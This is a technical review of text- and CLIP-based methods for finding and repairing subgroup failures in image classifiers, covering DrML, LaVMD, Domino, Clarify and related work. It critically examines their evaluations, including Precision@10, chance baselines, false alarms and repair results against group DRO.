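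The Waterbirds figure probably understates how well the sentences work. The evaluation set has about 1,200 images for 800 combinations of species and place, or 1.5 images per combination. The "true" accuracy of most subgroups is therefore very noisy. By comparison, FairFace has about 87 images per subgroup and dSpritesV about 240.

However, a method can get a high correlation on Waterbirds without any information about individual species. The classifier gets 32% of waterbirds on land right and 99.8% of landbirds on land. A method that used only the background and whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird would rank many of the 800 subgroups correctly. Computing the correlation separately for waterbirds on land, for example, would show whether the sentences also predict which species are hardest to classify.

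The correlations may also be lower for specialised images. *The Lie of the Average* (2025) compared CLIP's similarity scores for the names of medical classes with the similarity of the classes' images. The Spearman correlation was 0.59 for a dataset of eye photographs and 0.28 for one of skin lesions, and neither was statistically significant. The comparison measures similarity between classes, not accuracy on subgroups, but a text-based test would depend on the same link between words and images.

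### Sentences against generated images

The generated images in the table come from a diffusion model published in 2022. It removes random noise step by step, guided by a text, until a picture remains. Generating images is the obvious alternative to DrML because it also starts from a description but gives the classifier an actual image.

Sentences beat this baseline by a wide margin on dSpritesV (0.70 against 0.46) but only a small one on Waterbirds (0.65 against 0.60), although Zhang and colleagues conclude that the margin is large. On FairFace, a single generated image did better than a bare list of attributes, so the advantage of text there depends on the wording. They estimate that generating images takes thousands of times more computation than using text.

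Some of the generated images were bad enough to explain a weak correlation. One bird had lobster claws for a head, and one woman had arms growing out of her chest. The model generated an image of the historic site in Moscow for "red square".

Image generators have improved since then. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) reports that images from fine-tuned diffusion models closely resemble real images, and that classifiers trained only on them had surprisingly high worst-group accuracy. However, fine-tuning a generator on a subgroup requires real pictures of that subgroup, which the engineer lacks.

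Realistic generated images can also differ from photographs in ways that matter to a classifier. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) trained networks to tell generated images from real ones, and most were right over 98% of the time. A target classifier might therefore fail on a generated image because of traces left by the generator rather than what the image shows.

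So the 2022 comparison is weak evidence about which approach is better now. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) describes a more useful design. It compares two ways to estimate a chest X-ray classifier's performance, one using a small set of real images and the other using a generated set of the same size and demographic makeup. An engineer could test sentences the same way, against the few real images they might have of a rare subgroup.

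### Predicted and measured accuracy

Besides ranking subgroups, Zhang and colleagues used the sentences to predict the accuracy on each one. They merged similar subgroups into larger ones and compared the predictions with real images:

| Dataset | Subgroup | Predicted from text | Measured on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 0.326 | 0.323 |
| Waterbirds | landbirds on water | 0.703 | 0.652 |
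| Waterbirds | waterbirds on water | 0.931 | 0.955 |
| Waterbirds | landbirds on land | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| FairFace | Black | 0.913 | 0.900 |
| FairFace | Indian | 0.927 | 0.945 |
| FairFace | Asian | 0.931 | 0.938 |
| FairFace | White | 0.943 | 0.960 |
| dSpritesV | green triangles | 0.164 | 0.062 |
| dSpritesV | orange squares | 0.299 | 0.034 |
| dSpritesV | pink triangles | 0.504 | 0.986 |
| dSpritesV | red triangles | 0.565 | 0.995 |

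The Waterbirds predictions are off by only two percentage points on average, even though the measured accuracies range from 32% to almost 100%. Both bias-conflicting subgroups stand out clearly.

On FairFace the average error is even smaller, 1.4 points, but accuracy also varied much less between groups. Guessing the average of the four measured values, 93.6%, for every group would have given an average error of only 1.8 points. The predicted accuracy was correctly lowest for Black faces, which is not surprising, since Zhang and colleagues had built a training set in which only 0.3% of faces were Black. But the predictions understated the difference. The measured error rate was about 2.5 times as high for Black faces as for White ones, while the predicted rate was 1.5 times as high.

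On dSpritesV the average error is 32 points, even though this dataset has the highest rank correlation of the three. Both can be true because the sentences rank the groups correctly, with green triangles and orange squares below pink and red triangles, but are wrong about the classifier's accuracy. They predict that it will get about half of the pink and red triangles wrong, but it gets nearly all of them right.

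### Why the pink triangles are a false alarm

The classifier is 98.6% accurate on pink triangles, so they are not an error slice. Zhang and colleagues count them as a correctly identified one because the classifier never saw pink in training, but an unfamiliar colour is only a reason to suspect a failure.

Pink triangles don't meet the paper's own definition of an error slice either, which requires an error rate far above that of the whole test set. Green triangles and orange squares each make up roughly a tenth of the dSpritesV evaluation images, and the classifier gets almost all of them wrong, so the overall error rate must be at least 18%. The error rate on pink triangles is 1.4%. Red triangles are not an error slice for the same reason.

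The classifier's training may explain this result. It saw only orange triangles and green squares, so it could tell the two classes apart by colour or by shape. It evidently relied on colour, since it calls nearly every green triangle a square and nearly every orange square a triangle. Such a classifier probably treats pink and red as closer to orange than to green, in which case it would call any pink or red shape a triangle. It would then label pink triangles correctly, but only because of their colour, and the real failures would be pink and red squares. Neither is among the error slices listed in the paper. In the text-based test, however, the word "pink" pushed predictions towards "square".

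The false alarm also led to an unfair comparison with *Domino* (2022), which groups images using their CLIP vectors, their labels and the classifier's predictions. When Zhang and colleagues ran Domino on dSpritesV images that included the unseen colours, it found the orange squares and green triangles but not the pink triangles. They describe this as a failure, but Domino was right to leave the pink triangles out. Their other criticisms are stronger. For example, Domino described one group of Waterbirds images as "coast guards", although none of the photos showed any.

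No single cutoff on predicted accuracy would have separated the real failures from the false ones. Landbirds on water, a real failure, had a predicted accuracy of 70%, higher than the 50% predicted for pink triangles, a false one. Someone working only with text would have flagged the triangles first. The two examples involve different classifiers, so one could choose a cutoff for each, but calibrating those cutoffs would require images.

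### The words LaVMD found

For the CelebA classifier that fails on blond men, Jiang and colleagues report "man" and "beard" among the words with the largest gaps for blond hair. The first version of the paper also lists "jawline". For Waterbirds, the words for landbirds include "water", "sky" and "flight", and those for waterbirds include "forest". An engineer would probably guess both biases from these lists.

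Several of the words probably reflect the same problem. A classifier that relies on gender will fail on bearded blond people because they are men, whether or not beards affect its predictions. Similarly, "sky" may be on the list because of water, since pictures of the sea often show a lot of sky. The engineer can't tell from the list which word names the cause.

The best evidence that the words reflect the target classifier, and not just CLIP, is a control in the first version. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on a "fair" hair-colour classifier without the gender bias, and no gender-related words came up. They did the same for Waterbirds and found no bias related to water or land. CLIP may well associate blond hair with women by itself, but if that association were producing the result, "man" would have come up for the fair classifier too. CLIP was the same for the biased and fair classifiers,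 so the difference must come from the target classifier and the adapter fitted to it.

This is a good experiment, but small, with one fair classifier per dataset. It also tests only the words the researchers expected. For the fair CelebA classifier, LaVMD instead returned "blue" and "smile", which the researchers call new biased attributes. In the revised version, the words are "blue" and "grin". According to the first version's abstract, the method uncovers previously unknown bugs.

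These words are hard to interpret, since even a classifier without bugs produces a ranked list. "Blue" could refer to eyes, clothes or a background. In "a photo of blue and blond hair" it could also describe the hair, and a sentence about partly blue hair is a poor test of a classifier that separates blond from dark. One could easily check "smile" without CLIP by measuring the error gap directly on images, because CelebA has labels for smiling.

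### Checking words with the nearest images

Most words have no such annotations, so Jiang and colleagues check them with images that CLIP retrieves. In the first version they proceed as follows:

1. Put the word into a sentence of the form "a photo of {word}".
2. Among the images of the class, find the 30 whose CLIP vectors are closest to the vector of that sentence.
3. Run the target classifier on those 30 images and compute the error gap.

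For landbirds, this check supported water-related words from LaVMD and other methods. When the comparison was repeated without any landbirds on water in the data available to each method, LaVMD and DrML still produced water-related words. The words from Domino and B2T, a method that extracts keywords from captions of misclassified images, did much worse.

The check is partly circular, because CLIP supplies the text proxy and also selects the images meant to confirm the proxy's findings. Suppose CLIP places the word "sky" close to pictures of the open sea. The text proxy may then treat a sentence about sky much like one about water and give a large error gap. When CLIP retrieves landbird images that match "sky", it will return landbirds over the sea, and the classifier will fail on many of them. The check then appears to confirm that sky causes the errors, although water is the real cause.

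The result still has some value because the target classifier's mistakes on the retrieved images are real, but the word may not describe them correctly. A person could find out by looking through the 30 images and then collecting images of landbirds with sky but no water.

Thirty images is also a small sample. The first version's Waterbirds classifier gets 29% of landbirds on water wrong. On a test set in which half of the landbirds are on water, its error rate for the whole class is about 15%, so the true gap is 14 points. With 30 images, the standard error of the measured gap is about 8 points. Even if CLIP retrieved only landbirds on water, the check could show a gap near zero or one twice the true size.

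### Precision@10

The revised version compares LaVMD with other methods using Precision@10, which Yenamandra and colleagues also use and attribute to Domino. Each method produces a number of candidates, which are words for LaVMD and clusters of images for the others. Each candidate $\hat{s}$ ranks the test images from the best match to the worst. Its precision for a true failing subgroup $s$ is the share of its top $k$ images that belong to that subgroup:

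$$P_k(s,\hat{s}) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[x_{(i)} \in s\big]$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the image at rank $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The final score takes the best candidate for each of the $l$ failing subgroups and averages the results:

$$\text{Precision@}k = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{i=1}^{l} \max_{j} P_k(s_i,\hat{s}_j)$$

Waterbirds has two failing subgroups. If the best candidate for landbirds on water has ten correct images in its top ten, and the best candidate for waterbirds on land has nine, the score is $(1.0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95$.

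These are the scores in the revised LaVMD paper:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaVMD | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| FACTS | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| Domino | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

FACTS, by Yenamandra and colleagues, exaggerates a classifier's bias before clustering the images. Jiang and colleagues copied the scores for the other methods instead of rerunning them, and they list FACTS's score on CelebA as 1.0 when the original paper reports 0.9. The copied scores are also for ResNet-50 classifiers, while LaVMD was tested on ResNet-18.

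The differences on the two easier datasets are tiny. CelebA has a single failing subgroup, so 1.0 and 0.9 differ by one image out of ten. On Waterbirds, 1.0 and 0.95 differ by one image out of twenty. NICO++ has 30 failing subgroups, so it gives a more meaningful comparison. LaVMD does about twice as well as Domino there and slightly worse than FACTS, a respectable result for a method that picks its candidates without using any failing images.

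There is also some doubt about how LaVMD's scores were calculated, because the revised paper's formula for Precision@10 and the sentence describing it give different quantities to maximise. Choosing the candidate with the highest precision requires knowing the true subgroups, which an engineer doesn't know. If the quantity maximised were something else, such as the error gap, a high score would be harder to achieve and more relevant to an engineer.

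### What chance would score

A score of 0.95 on Waterbirds is less impressive than it sounds, because random rankings would also score high. Half of the landbirds in the test set are on water, so a candidate that ranked landbirds at random would have a precision of 0.5 on average. Precision@10 counts only the best candidate for each subgroup, and LaVMD is allowed 36 candidates per class. The best of 36 random rankings would have about eight correct images in its top ten, for an average score of 0.82.

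LaVMD still does better than that, since random rankings would reach 0.95 or more only about 2% of the time. Chance is a much smaller problem on CelebA, where only about one blond person in 15 is a man. The best of 36 random rankings would score about 0.27 there, compared with LaVMD's 1.0.

But beating random rankings mostly shows that CLIP can find pictures of water and of men. LaVMD uses CLIP alone to rank the images for each word, so the target classifier affects the score only through the choice of the 36 words. Any list of 36 words that includes "water" would get the same precision for landbirds on water, even if someone had written it without testing the classifier.

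To measure how much that choice contributes, one could score 36 random words from the candidate list in the same way and compare the result with LaVMD's. Yenamandra and colleagues report a similar comparison for their own method on NICO++. Clustering images by their CLIP vectors alone scored 0.38, and adding the scores of their deliberately biased classifier raised this to 0.62. LaVMD's 0.56 is well above 0.38, but a list of words is not directly comparable to a set of clusters.

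### What Precision@10 leaves out

Precision@10 doesn't depend on where the right candidate appears in the list, or on how many of the other candidates are wrong. If "water" were 36th, an engineer would have to go through 35 false alarms before reaching it, but the score would be the same as if it were first.

Yenamandra and colleagues recognise part of this problem and add a measure of ordering. They sort the candidates by the classifier's accuracy and check whether those made up mostly of bias-conflicting images come first. On NICO++, FACTS scored 0.97 on this measure and Domino 0.92, where 1 is perfect. A similar score for LaVMD would be more informative than its Precision@10, because the text proxy is meant to order words by error gap.

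Ten images are also a small part of a subgroup. Yenamandra and colleagues measured how much of each failing subgroup in NICO++ the best candidate recovered, and the average was 34% for FACTS and 15% for Domino. That may be enough to name the subgroup, but not to estimate how often the classifier fails on it.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) accounts for false alarms by reporting a false discovery rate, the share of a method's findings that are not true failures, alongside a discovery rate, the share of true failures that the method finds. The study used 100 artificial datasets and planted one to three failures in each classifier. It confirmed that the classifiers were about 99% accurate on other images and almost always wrong on the planted failures, so that anything else a method reported could count as false. Many of the methods'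 mistakes came from merging several true failures into one.

A coherent set of images can also mislead the person looking at it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) asked people to look at groups of images from several bug-finding methods and describe where the classifier fails. People often found a description that fitted most images in a group, but this didn't mean the classifier failed on all images fitting that description. The study therefore warns against judging a method by how many of its images match a common description, which is close to what Precision@10 measures.

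### Removing the failing images

Text-based testing should have its greatest advantage when the available images include no examples of the failure. To show this, Jiang and colleagues removed all bias-conflicting images from the Waterbirds validation set. Domino's Precision@10 fell from 1.0 to 0.75, while LaVMD's stayed at 0.95.

Domino's result is probably even worse than it looks. Its score of 0.75 is slightly below the 0.82 expected from 36 random rankings per class, so if Domino had that many candidates, it may have found nothing. This makes sense because Domino learns its clusters from the validation set, and the classifier makes few mistakes on the images that were left.

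LaVMD's score, however, could not have changed when the validation images were removed, because it doesn't use them to choose its words. The adapter learned from the training set, which still contained both failing subgroups. A harder test would remove these subgroups from the adapter's images as well. The adapter would then have to predict how the target responds to a waterbird on land without any examples of one, as it would for an engineer worried about conditions missing from all the available data.

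DrML's dSpritesV experiment comes closer to this. It is the only experiment that tested combinations the classifier never saw in training, which were green triangles and orange squares. Probing with sentences identified both as failures, but it also produced the false alarms about pink and red triangles.

### Failures nobody planted

All these tests have the same weakness as DrML's attribute lists, because the researchers knew the answer beforehand. Many earlier papers had described the biases in LaVMD's classifiers. If a list contains "man", "beard", "blue" and "grin", someone who already knows about the gender bias can easily recognise the first two as a discovery, but anyone else would have to investigate all four.

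Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++ also have only 33 failing subgroups between them, while the original evaluation of *Domino* used 1,235. In that evaluation, Domino found 36% of the failing subgroups and produced the exact name of the failing subgroup in 35% of settings, far below its scores of 0.9 on CelebA and 1.0 on Waterbirds. LaVMD's scores on those two datasets may be just as poor a guide to how it would do on a broader test.

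*GH-ESD* (2025) criticises benchmarks such as Waterbirds and NICO++ for relying on artificial correlations. For its own benchmark, experts labelled real failures of several object detectors and a segmentation model, which marks the outline of each object. DrML and LaVMD would need changes to run on this benchmark, because they test classifiers that give a whole image one label.

*Say My Name* (2024) took a method that names biases from images and tried it on a classifier with no planted bias. The test used ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often misclassify, and ordinary images of the same 200 categories. One of the keywords was "crab", which the paper interprets as a sign that the classifier confuses two closely related species. This interpretation is plausible and could be useful, but there is no list of the classifier's true failures to check the keywords against,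 so one can't calculate a success rate.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of DrML, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried to replicate LaVMD. The closest thing to a replication of DrML is the landbird experiment in the first version of LaVMD, where Jiang and colleagues ran DrML and also got words related to water. That supports DrML's most prominent finding, but not its correlations or predicted accuracies.

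If a classifier's failures aren't already known, the only way to find out whether a word names a real one is to test it on images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) automates this testing with a language model, which proposes several explanations for a classifier's behaviour, writes code for experiments on the classifier, and revises its explanations until it has confirmed or rejected each one. Testing "pink" this way would have taken only a few drawings of pink triangles and pink squares.

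## Repairing a classifier with text

A sentence that exposes a failure can also be used as training data. "A photo of a mallard in the bamboo forest" describes a waterbird, so its label is known, and CLIP turns the sentence into a vector. DrML and LaVMD both continue training the classifier's final layer on such vectors, then test it on real images.

A successful repair is also evidence that the diagnosis is correct. The extra training uses no images of waterbirds on land, so accuracy on them should improve only if the classifier uses features that the sentences share with those images. A classifier that predicts "waterbird" more often will also get more of these images right, but it will mislabel more landbirds, so accuracy on landbirds has to be checked too.

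### How sentences change the final layer

Let $z$ be the vector the final layer receives for a sentence. In DrML this is CLIP's text vector, and in LaVMD it is the adapter's output. Let $w$ be the weights for "waterbird" minus those for "landbird", and let $y$ be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. With the usual logistic loss, one training step of size $\eta$ is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\sigma(-y\,w \cdot z)\,y z, \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

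The factor $\sigma(-y\,w \cdot z)$ is close to zero for sentences that the classifier confidently gets right and close to one for those it gets badly wrong, so misclassified sentences change the weights most.

In an invented example, the first feature describes the bird's shape (1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and the second the background (1 for water, −1 for land). A classifier with the weights $(1, 2)$ relies mainly on the background. An image of a waterbird on land has the features $(1, -1)$ and a score of −1, so the classifier labels it a landbird. Suppose the matching sentence gives the slightly different vector $(0.8, -0.7)$. Two steps with $\eta = 1$ change the weights to $(1.52, 1.55)$ and then $(1.89, 1.22)$. The image now scores 0.67 and gets the right label, although both steps used only the sentence. A sentence about a landbird on water, with the vector $(-0.8, 0.7)$ and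 $y = -1$, would change the weights by the same amounts.

Training for too long can create a new bug. When the sentences describe only the failing subgroups, every waterbird is on land and every landbird is on water, which reverses the original correlation. With enough steps, the background weight would become negative, and the classifier would treat land as a sign of a waterbird. Images with subgroup labels make it much easier to decide when to stop.

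### DrML's results and group DRO

Zhang and colleagues trained their classifiers for up to ten more epochs on sentences about the failing subgroups and kept the version of each with the lowest loss on text. They compared the repaired classifiers with one trained from scratch on all their sentences and with two methods that train on images. One of these, JTT ("just train twice"), trains a second time with more weight on the images that the first model got wrong.

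The other method is group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss on whichever subgroup has the highest loss instead of the average over all images:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $P_g$ for the images of subgroup $g$. The method needs an attribute label, such as "land" or "water", on every training image to identify the image's subgroup.

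The table shows accuracy on Waterbirds images, in percent.

| Subgroup | Original | Repaired with text | Text from scratch | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterbirds on land | 32.3 | 55.6 | 56.4 | 58.7 | 73.7 |
| landbirds on water | 65.2 | 82.7 | 77.5 | 74.7 | 81.6 |
| waterbirds on water | 95.5 | 97.0 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 94.7 |
| landbirds on land | 99.8 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 94.4 |

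Both failing subgroups improved by more than 17 points, and the other two barely changed. A general shift towards one class can't explain this, because it would have helped one failing subgroup and harmed the other. This is good evidence that DrML's sentences affect how the classifier uses the background.

The repair is only partial. The classifier still gets 44% of waterbirds on land wrong, and group DRO's accuracy on them is 18 points higher. Zhang and colleagues say their method performs similarly to group DRO and outperforms JTT. It does outperform JTT on three of the four subgroups, but not on the worst one. The percentages are consistent with 133 images of waterbirds on land. With that many images, JTT would have classified four more correctly than the repaired model, and the text-only classifier one more than the repaired model. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

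A classifier trained from scratch on a balanced set of sentences, covering every species in every place, did as well on waterbirds on land as the one repaired with sentences about only the failing combinations. The repair shows that text can stand in for images here, but not that someone had to find the failing subgroup first. Targeting the sentences did help preserve accuracy on the other subgroups.

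On FairFace, text hardly helped. Accuracy rose from 90.0% to 90.7% for Black faces and from 96.0% to 96.3% for White faces, so the gap shrank by only about half a point. This classifier was trained on few Black faces and showed no clear spurious correlation. A phrase such as "a photo of a Black elderly woman" probably can't replace the variety of real faces missing from the training set.

Group DRO only works well if something stops the network from memorising its training images. Once a network fits every image, the loss is near zero in every subgroup, so group DRO has no worst subgroup to improve. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA with both group DRO and ordinary training. Stopping training early raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 88.3% on CelebA and 86.0% on Waterbirds. The 73.7% that DrML reports for group DRO may therefore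 understate the method, especially since Zhang and colleagues chose that model by its overall validation loss.

### LaVMD's repair

LaVMD trains the target's final layer on the adapter's outputs for sentences, then uses the new layer with the target's own feature extractor. The extractor doesn't change, so the repair can only reweight information that the target already computes.

In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

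| Final layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| Trained further on text | 73.7% | 81.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the validation images | 81.3% | 85.5% |

Fine-tuning on sentences made from templates achieves about 82% of the improvement from fine-tuning on images for Waterbirds and 92% for CelebA. But it also lowers average accuracy on CelebA by 10.3 points.

In the first version of the paper, the repair raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 30.2% to 82.2% and lowered the average from 95.5% to 88.8%. If no subgroup is below 82.2%, the lower average must come from dark-haired people. Given the subgroup shares in the paper, their error rate rose from 1.4% to at least 10%. The repaired classifier evidently labels many more people blond, a kind of general shift that DrML's results rule out for Waterbirds. The repair may also have reduced the classifier's reliance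 on gender, but the rise in worst-group accuracy doesn't show how much each change contributed.

As in DrML, the original final layer contributes little. In the first version, a layer trained from scratch on text reached 75.8% on Waterbirds and 81.7% on CelebA, compared with 78.3% and 82.2% for the repaired layer. Jiang and colleagues also trained on text after applying methods that already use subgroup labels. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 76.4% to 79.0% after group DRO, and from 77.4% to 82.6% after SUBG, which balances the sizes of the subgroups. On CelebA, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.7 points after group DRO and 2.2 points after SUBG. Jiang and colleagues suggest that their sentences may be too simple to improve a model that is already robust.

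### Labelled images in a text-only repair

In the revised version, Jiang and colleagues kept the repaired model with the best worst-group accuracy, which can only be computed using images labelled with both class and attribute. They therefore needed labelled images to choose a model, even though all the training examples were sentences. This choice can matter a great deal, because too much training on text may reverse the shortcut and too little leaves it in place.

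An engineer who has those images could also train on them, and fine-tuning on the validation images gave better results on both datasets. Text therefore has no demonstrated advantage over images in the setting that LaVMD's experiment simulates. Text might still be useful when there are enough labelled images to choose a model but too few to train one, though the experiment doesn't test this.

DrML's repair is better evidence for the text-only claim, because Zhang and colleagues selected the model by its loss on text. They gained 23 points on waterbirds on land without using any images beyond those used to train the original classifier. But their attribute list already included the backgrounds.

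### Clarify

Language can also guide a repair without replacing the images. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, built a tool in which a person describes the failure and CLIP finds the training images that match the description. The procedure has four steps:

1. The tool shows validation images of one class, with the correctly classified ones on one side and the misclassified ones on the other.
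2. The user completes a sentence about what the AI is often wrong on, for example with "forest".
3. CLIP measures how similar each validation image is to the description, and the tool shows how well a threshold on that similarity separates errors from correct predictions. The user can then try other words.
4. The tool splits the training images of that class at the threshold and retrains the final layer.

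The feedback in step 3 is an error score. If the best threshold separates the two kinds of images with accuracy $a$, counting both kinds equally, the score is $2(a - 0.5)$. An uninformative description scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

For the retraining, let $D_>$ be the images above the threshold and $D_\le$ the rest. The loss is

$$\max\big(\mathcal{L}(D_>),\; \mathcal{L}(D_\le)\big)$$

Clarify works like group DRO with two groups, except that CLIP predicts which group each image belongs to. The modality gap does little harm, because CLIP is only used to compare different images against the same text, and the classifier never receives a text vector. But Clarify can't repair a failure on a subgroup that is missing from the training images.

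Lee and colleagues tested the tool on 26 people recruited online, who had some programming experience but didn't necessarily know anything about machine learning. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. The table shows the results, in percent, for classifiers built on a version of CLIP.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
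|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| Standard, balanced classes | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Clarify, mean of participants | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| Group DRO | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

On CelebA, the average participant came within six points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy without labelling any images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 6.4 points, but average accuracy fell by 12. With a larger CLIP model, a description written by one of the researchers raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 79.5% to 81.8%.

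These figures are somewhat optimistic, for the same reason as LaVMD's. Participants could submit several descriptions, and the results use the one from each person that gave the highest worst-group accuracy. A real user would have to choose by the error score, which needs no attribute labels.

The row for balanced classes also helps in interpreting LaVMD's results. Giving the blond and dark-haired classes equal weight, without using any information about gender, more than doubles worst-group accuracy on CelebA but lowers it on Waterbirds. An improvement on Waterbirds is therefore better evidence that a repair has weakened the spurious correlation, since much of an improvement on CelebA could come from predicting "blond" more often.

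The most effective descriptions that participants wrote for CelebA included "men", but also "pink", "smiles" and "white backgrounds". Some of these may have worked because retraining gave more weight to blond people in general. So a description can lead to a successful repair without naming the cause of the failure.

Lee and colleagues then used the tool themselves on ImageNet and found 31 failures that they believe nobody had reported. For instance, the classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the hard images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, though the classifier still got most of the hard images wrong.

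They also retrained with the top keywords from B2T, the caption-based method. Accuracy on the images matching those keywords fell from 45.2% to 44.3%. The two sets of images differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the choice of words matters more on ImageNet than it did in DrML's Waterbirds experiment.

### Repairing failures on unseen images

Unlike Clarify and group DRO, training on text could repair a failure on images that nobody has collected. Zhang and colleagues claim this for DrML, but their table of repair results covers only Waterbirds and FairFace, whose training sets contain some images of every failing subgroup. To test the claim, one could train the dSpritesV classifier on sentences about green triangles and orange squares, then check its accuracy on images of them.

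A repair might work for a wider range of images if it used richer text than DrML's templates, such as the descriptions in *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation*. A repair that works for common waterbird species on land may still fail for species that are rare in the training set, so the test images should include them.

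## Other ways to link a classifier to CLIP's text encoder

LaVMD converts a sentence into the target classifier's features and checks which label the classifier assigns. Several other methods instead compare the text's vector with vectors from the final layer's score, $w_k \cdot f(x) + b_k$. Comparing the text for "wheels" with an image's features $f(x)$ indicates whether the classifier has detected wheels in that image, while comparing it with the weights $w_k$ for "truck" indicates whether wheels raise the score for that class. An engineer still has to measure errors on images, because neither comparison counts them.

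### Text-to-Concept

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, move a classifier's features into CLIP's space with an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant. They choose the matrix $Q$ and the constant $q$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \lVert Q f(x) + q - E_I(x) \rVert^2$$

This is the reverse of LaVMD's adapter, which starts from CLIP's vector. A concept's score for an image is the cosine similarity between $Qf(x)+q$ and the concept's text vector, averaged over several templates.

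With their features mapped, vision transformers trained on ImageNet images without labels sorted images into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy, using only the category names. But most models were barely better than chance at recognising digits, which are of little use for classifying ImageNet.

A high similarity can still mislead. If most lobsters in the training pictures are red, the map may place any lobster near "red food", even if the classifier's features contain no information about colour. Moayeri and colleagues found that "American lobster" ranked high for "red food", but within that class, pictures of uncooked lobsters were the least similar to the phrase, so the features evidently contain some information about colour.

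Text-to-Concept has no fixed definition of a bug, but it can be used, for example, to compare two collections of images. Similarity to "indoors" was clearly higher for ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken in people's homes, than for ImageNet. The comparison shows how the collections differ, but an engineer would have to check separately whether the difference causes errors.

Another use is to build a new classifier whose only inputs are an image's similarities to named concepts. On RIVAL10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 28 annotated attributes, such a classifier was 93.8% accurate. It labelled one truck a ship, and the concept that favoured "ship" most was "blue", probably because of the sky. But this classifier has a newly trained final layer, so the original may not share the bug.

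### Concept predicates and heatmaps

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) compares two concepts on the same image, because it is hard to say how similar an image has to be to "wheels" before the classifier counts as having noticed wheels. The paper uses the map from Text-to-Concept, and its predicate "wheels > ears" is true if the mapped features are more similar to "wheels" than to "ears".

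An engineer can combine predicates into rules, such as "if the classifier predicts truck, then wheels > ears". A classifier satisfies a rule if the rule holds for every image in a chosen set, so a single exception is a bug. The exception may be a truck that the classifier labelled correctly but for a doubtful reason.

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) turns the predicates into heatmaps. For 18 concepts, a heatmap shows the share of images on which each of the $18 \times 18$ predicates comparing two concepts is true. Subtracting the heatmap for misclassified images from the one for correctly classified images shows which comparisons change when the classifier fails.

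They tested a ResNet-18 that misclassified 163 of the 5,000 test images in RIVAL10. CLIP classified 145 of these correctly, and for each of them Hu and colleagues asked where the mistake arose:

1. Map the ResNet's features for the image into CLIP's space.
2. Classify the mapped features with CLIP's text vectors for the ten classes.
3. If the result is wrong, blame the feature extractor.
4. If the result is right, blame the final layer, since the features evidently contained enough information.

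The procedure attributed 61 errors to the feature extractor and 84 to the final layer. Repairs that retrain only the final layer, like LaVMD's, are most likely to fix the 84.

Hu and colleagues tested the procedure by replacing the weights of a few neurons with random numbers. It correctly attributed 91% of errors when the damage was throughout the feature extractor and 98% when it was in the final layer. But when they damaged only one late block of the feature extractor, the procedure wrongly attributed 72% of errors to the final layer. The damaged networks also got most images wrong, which makes them a poor model of a classifier with 97% accuracy. The map is another source of error, since it accounts for 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors and good features can look bad where it is inaccurate.

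The heatmaps for individual classes are based on very few images. For example, only eight trucks had a feature-extractor error. Several predicates about wheels and text were true 25 to 45 percentage points more or less often for these trucks than for correctly classified ones, but with eight trucks, a difference of 25 points is only two images.

The case study also uses heatmaps to flag likely mistakes while the classifier is running. The check flags a new image if its predicates look more like those of past errors than those of past successes. The summary of contributions gives a detection accuracy of about 80%, but in the results table the check caught only 16.3% of misclassifications overall, while passing 95.1% of correct predictions. On a test set of about 41 errors and 1,209 correct predictions, that would mean roughly seven true alarms and 59 false ones. The table's figures for single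 classes are all 50% or higher, which can't average to 16.3%, so Hu and colleagues must have calculated the overall figure differently. The check did better on images with tiny changes designed to fool the classifier, catching 63% to 74% of them in four of five tests.

### TextCAVs

To compare a text with a classifier's weights, one has to bring the text into the classifier's feature space. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, train two linear layers for this. One, $H$, maps CLIP's vectors to the classifier's features, and the other, $G$, maps the features back. Both learn from images, for which both models provide vectors. The classifier has no features for sentences, so for a text vector $t$ the training instead penalises the round trip:

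$$\lVert G(H(t)) - t \rVert$$

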